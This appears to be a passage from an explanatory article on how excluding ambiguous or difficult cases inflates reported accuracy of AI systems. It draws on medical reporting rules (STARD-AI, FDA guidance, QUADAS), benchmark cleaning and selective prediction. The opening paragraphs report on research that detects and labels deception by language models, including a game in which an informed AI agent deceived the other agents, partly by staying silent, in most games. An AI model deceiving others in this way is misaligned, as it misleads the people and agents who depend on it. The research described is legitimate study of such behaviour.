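The two detectors have similar AUCs but differ more at a fixed false-alarm rate. When 2% of neutral turns triggered a false alarm, the falsification probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive records, while the combined detector caught 35.9%. Both the detector and the target changed, so this 21-point gap does not measure overestimation alone. At a 1% false-alarm rate, even the falsification probe caught only 18.9%.

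Sometimes the label depends on how researchers word the judge's prompt. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares two judge prompts on the same answers. For 200 answers from an ordinary model, the judge labelled 23.5% deceptive with one prompt and 30.0% with the other. For 200 answers from a model that had been trained further, the figures were 57.5% and 74.0%.

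The two prompts gave different labels to 33 of the trained model's answers, and the stricter prompt labeled all 33 deceptive. Dropping them would give a deception rate of 69%, which would look more certain than either original figure because the data would no longer show the disagreement. Instead, the researchers had a person sort the disputed answers into deceptive, truthful and ambiguous without seeing either label.

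*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) puts mixed behaviour in its own category. In its game, four AI agents choose between rooms, and only one agent knows which room is deadly. The study classifies that agent's behaviour as honest, deceptive, or mixed if it was both in the same game. Deception includes staying silent about the danger. Three judges agreed on the exact type of behaviour in 346 of 392 games, and three human annotators matched the final classification 85% of the time on a sample of 24.

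The informed agent was deceptive in 73% of all games. At least 79 games were honest, so at most about 7% were mixed. Dropping the mixed games would raise the deception rate to 78% at most, which would make the models look less honest.

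## Reporting rules for excluded cases

Readers can calculate how much a test overestimates an AI system's reliability only if researchers publish which cases they left out and how the system did on them. More than 300 medical journals endorse a checklist that covers part of this, STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), for studies that compare a test with a reference standard. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* gives the 2015 version. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) describes 18 new or modified items for AI studies, developed through a process with more than 240 participants.

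These are the items that bear on excluded cases, with the AI numbering from *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*:

| What researchers should report | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria | 6 | 7 (separately for patients and for data, in the order applied) |
| Whether patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series | 9 | 10 |
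| How they handled indeterminate results | 15 | 19 |
| How they handled missing data | 16 | 20 |
| A diagram of how many patients reached each stage | 19 | 24 |
| Severity of disease, and other diagnoses among people without it | 21 | 26 |
| Test results set against the reference standard | 23 | 30 |
| Whether the data match the population the system is meant for | – | 28 |

According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that works through the checklist, the eligibility item is one of four revised in the AI version. Separating patient criteria from data criteria is useful because the two kinds of exclusion have different consequences. Leaving children out of a study doesn't matter to a clinic that treats only adults. If the study also leaves out blurred scans of adults, its score won't cover some of the cases the clinic sees. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving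 artificial intelligence* makes the same distinction for trials, where a minimum image resolution is one example of a data criterion.

EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* explains the reporting item on results that are neither positive nor negative, which make up as many as 40% of results for some tests. Researchers should report how many there were and why they occurred, because a test that often gives no clear result is less useful, even if it is accurate the rest of the time. The explanation describes a "worst-case" count, which is the same as intention-to-diagnose, and a "best-case" count, which treats every such result as correct.

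Neither checklist has an item for the software's answers on scans that the researchers excluded before scoring. A paper can therefore follow every rule and report only the share of cases excluded, not the software's accuracy on them. STARD also covers only reporting, so a study that excludes every borderline patient still complies if it describes the exclusion clearly.

### What the FDA recommends

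American regulators have gone further on which patients a study should include. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns companies that "eliminating the difficult cases produces an overly optimistic picture" of a device. It recommends studying patients across the entire range of disease, including people with other conditions that could cause a wrong result. The guidance is not binding, and it covers only tests whose final result is either positive or negative.

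Companies should also state how many people they planned to test, how many they tested, and how many they analysed and omitted. They can keep equivocal results in the analysis by calculating accuracy twice, once counting those results as positive and once counting them as negative.

The FDA also wants the number of ambiguous results given separately for people with and without the disease. The rates can differ between the two groups. In the German eye-screening study, IDx-DR gave no result for 33% of all patients, but for 42% of those with referable disease and 31% of the rest.

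Guidance specific to AI is newer. The FDA issued the draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* for comment in January 2025. Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, a legal commentary, reports that companies should document how they collected and annotated their test data, what reference standard they used, and whether the test data are independent of the training data.

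### Test sets for screening programmes

Screening software is used mostly on healthy people, so a test set of obvious cancers and obviously healthy patients would be especially misleading. *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) sets out 15 principles, drawn from a literature review and from advisers to the UK's national screening committee.

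Five of the recommendations concern which images to include in the test set. The images should represent everyone the programme will screen, come from several centres, vary in technical quality, and not have been used to develop the software. Researchers should also collect them consecutively or at random. Because a consecutive series may contain very few cases of a rare disease, Chalkidou and colleagues propose keeping every diseased person from the series and a random sample of the healthy ones. This raises the share of diseased cases without letting anyone pick the clearest examples.

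The other principles cover comparison and scoring. Developers should test only a few versions of a system on the same images, because picking the best of many inflates the result. Human readers used for comparison should have the expertise normal for the programme, and researchers should report how much these readers agree with each other. Researchers should also report the threshold used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

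Evaluations should also report the share of people whose images the AI could not analyse, so that a programme can compare it with its existing rate. UK breast screening accepts a technical recall rate below 0.7% of women, and eye screening accepts 2 to 4% of images as ungradable. (The article attributes the second figure to "data encryption standards", evidently a wrong expansion of the initials for diabetic eye screening.) IDx-DR rejected the photographs of about a quarter of patients at the German diabetes centre, where staff did not use eye drops.

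Archived images can hide such failures. If a photographer needed three attempts, the archive may hold only the last one. Chalkidou and colleagues point out that nobody can then tell how often a clinic had to retake a picture, and software tested on the archive will appear to fail less often than it would on first attempts.

### Judging a study's exclusions

Reviewers of medical studies use a separate tool, QUADAS (Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies), to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. To assess patient selection, reviewers using the second version check whether the study enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided recruiting the sick and the healthy separately, and avoided inappropriate exclusions (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2023, *Assessing risk of bias and applicability*).

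One of their examples of an inappropriate exclusion is an ultrasound study of abdominal pain that leaves out very heavy patients, who are harder to scan. A study can also exclude patients without a written rule. A blood test for clots in the lung gives more false positives in older people, so an emergency department study can overstate the test's specificity because no elderly patients took part. Patients who drop out after enrolment, for instance because a scan was unreadable, come under a different heading, "flow and timing".

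Reviewers rate the risk of bias under each heading as low, high or unclear. A single bad answer doesn't settle the rating. For example, reviewers can accept separate samples of sick and healthy people if both are random draws from one consecutive series, a design close to the one Chalkidou and colleagues propose for rare diseases.

A third version appeared in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, its headings are participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. Reviewers using *Quadas-3* (2026) rate each accuracy figure instead of the study as a whole. When a paper reports accuracy both with and without unreadable cases, as the pooled heart-scan study did, reviewers can now rate the two figures differently.

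QUADAS-3 is a general tool for diagnostic tests, but a related tool for prediction models has an AI version, *PROBAST+AI* (2025). It has separate questions about how developers built a model and how they evaluated it.

### How far practice falls short

Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, gathered reviewers' ratings of AI studies. The reviewers had rated 243 of 423 studies (57.5%) as having a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, and 37.1% as having a high or unclear risk in flow and timing, the category that covers patients missing from the analysis.

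"High or unclear" combines two different problems. In the reviews of CT, MRI and similar scans, 16 of 115 studies had a high risk in patient selection and 54 had an unclear one, so the more common problem was that reviewers couldn't tell how the researchers had chosen their patients. The 57.5% is therefore the share of studies in which reviewers could not rule out inflated scores, not the share shown to have them. The reviews also date from 2020 or earlier, before STARD-AI, and only 27 of them used QUADAS. Jayakumar and colleagues called for an AI-specific version of such tools.

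Compliance with the item on indeterminate results is much worse. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2022) checked 114 diagnostic studies of all kinds in the journal *European Radiology*, which in 2017 began encouraging authors to follow STARD. Only 7 of 42 studies from 2015 and 4 of 72 from 2019 explained how they had handled indeterminate results. Over the same period, the share with a diagram of patient numbers rose from 21% to 50%, and the average number of items reported rose from 15.1 to 16.3 out of 29.

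The decline in reports of indeterminate results is based on 11 papers and could be chance. Some of the other 103 studies may also have had no indeterminate results to report. Stahl and colleagues had a similar problem with a different item, which they left out of their count because they couldn't tell whether a paper had omitted it or it didn't apply. But a study with no indeterminate results could have complied by saying so.

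Reviewers sometimes exclude ambiguous cases themselves. *Machine Learning for diagnosis of malignant thyroid nodules based on thyroid ultrasound*, a December 2025 review, excluded all indeterminate diagnoses. Doctors could use help with these cases, which include nodules whose cell samples fall into two middle categories of the standard grading system, neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant.

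### Applying the medical rules to language models

*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, February 2026) presents an international consensus checklist meant to make medical studies of these models transparent and comparable. The checklist does not cover benchmarks for coding or mathematics.

Some builders of those benchmarks already disclose much of what STARD would require. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI published the number of tasks screened, the share removed, the reasons for rejection and the rule for combining three developers' ratings. It did not publish a separate score for the rejected tasks.

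The medical reporting guideline STARD-AI requires researchers to state whether their data match the population a system is meant for. An eye-screening programme can describe its patients, but this requirement is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which has no defined population of requests. Its developer therefore can't easily show that a removed question was rare. However, benchmark builders can often publish the removed questions in a separate file, with the reason for each removal. Anyone could then test a new model on the ambiguous ones, which is seldom possible with confidential medical scans.

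The FDA guidance also warns against "discrepant resolution", in which researchers recheck only the cases where the new test disagrees with the existing answer. This practice is common in cleaning benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues did something similar when they read only the questions that at least one model had got wrong. In the word-sense study, lexicographers likewise received the items where GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label.

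Suppose a model matches the answer key on 900 of 1,000 questions. Experts review the other 100 and find that the model was right and the key wrong on 60, so the score rises from 90% to 96%. But nobody has checked the 900 matches, and if the model and the key share a mistake on 2% of them, another 18 answers are wrong and the true score is 94.2%. The FDA's remedy is to recheck at least some of the cases where the model and the key agree. A random sample of 100 or 200 would give a rough estimate of the shared mistakes.

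### Letting the system decline

Some exclusions are part of how a system works. In *selective prediction*, a system may decline a case instead of answering it, usually when its confidence is below a set threshold. Its performance then needs two numbers:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error rate on answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

Neither is enough alone. The systems below have the same error rate on 1,000 cases each:

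| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 900 | 500 |
| Wrong | 36 | 20 |
| Error rate on answered cases | 4% | 4% |
| Coverage | 90% | 50% |
| Declined | 100 | 500 |

Someone has to handle the declined cases. If a doctor takes them over and gets 10% of them wrong, A and the doctor together make 46 errors, while B and the doctor make 70. If the doctor gets only 2% wrong, the totals are 38 with A and 30 with B. The totals are equal when the doctor gets 4% wrong, which is the error rate the two systems share. Whatever the doctor's error rate, B takes up five times as much of the doctor's time.

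The same holds for other costs, such as an unnecessary referral or a delay. Let *c* be the cost of a declined case as a fraction of the cost of a wrong answer:

cost per case = coverage × error rate + (1 − coverage) × *c*

If two systems have the same error rate, the one that answers more cases is better whenever *c* is above that rate. In this example, A is better unless declining a case is less than a twenty-fifth as bad as making a mistake.

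A fairer comparison would set both systems to the same coverage. A could decline another 400 cases, those where it is least confident in its answers. If 30 of its 36 errors were among them, it would make 6 errors on 500 cases, or 1.2%, and clearly beat B. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, about 16 of the errors would be among the 400, and its error rate would stay at 4%. Plotting the error rate at every level of coverage shows how well a system's confidence predicts its errors.

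Before they see the test results, developers should set the confidence threshold below which the system declines to answer. Reitsma and colleagues warn that choosing a diagnostic cut-off on the test data tends to inflate accuracy, especially in small studies, and choosing the threshold for declining that way carries the same risk.

### Who decides what to decline

In the example from the start, a system is right on 95% of 900 ordinary cases and 65% of 100 difficult ones. If the test builders remove the 100 difficult cases, they publish an error rate of 5%, but the system still answers such cases in use, where its error rate is 8%. If the system itself declines the same 100 cases, its error rate on answered cases is also 5%, with 90% coverage, and these figures describe what users will get.

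Test builders can also use information that a system lacks, such as a biopsy, five radiologists' votes, or the answers of other models. The language models tested on Arabic comments could barely tell disputed comments from unanimous ones, so a test without the disputed comments would make the models look more cautious than they are.

An exclusion rule that people write can still be fair if the product also applies it in use. A screening camera might reject any photograph below a certain sharpness and tell the operator to send the patient to an eye doctor. Researchers who apply the same rule to their test set and count the rejected patients as declined are testing the product as it works in the clinic. In pedestrian detection, the rule that leaves out anyone shorter than 50 pixels applies only in scoring, and a car on the road still has to avoid those distant pedestrians.
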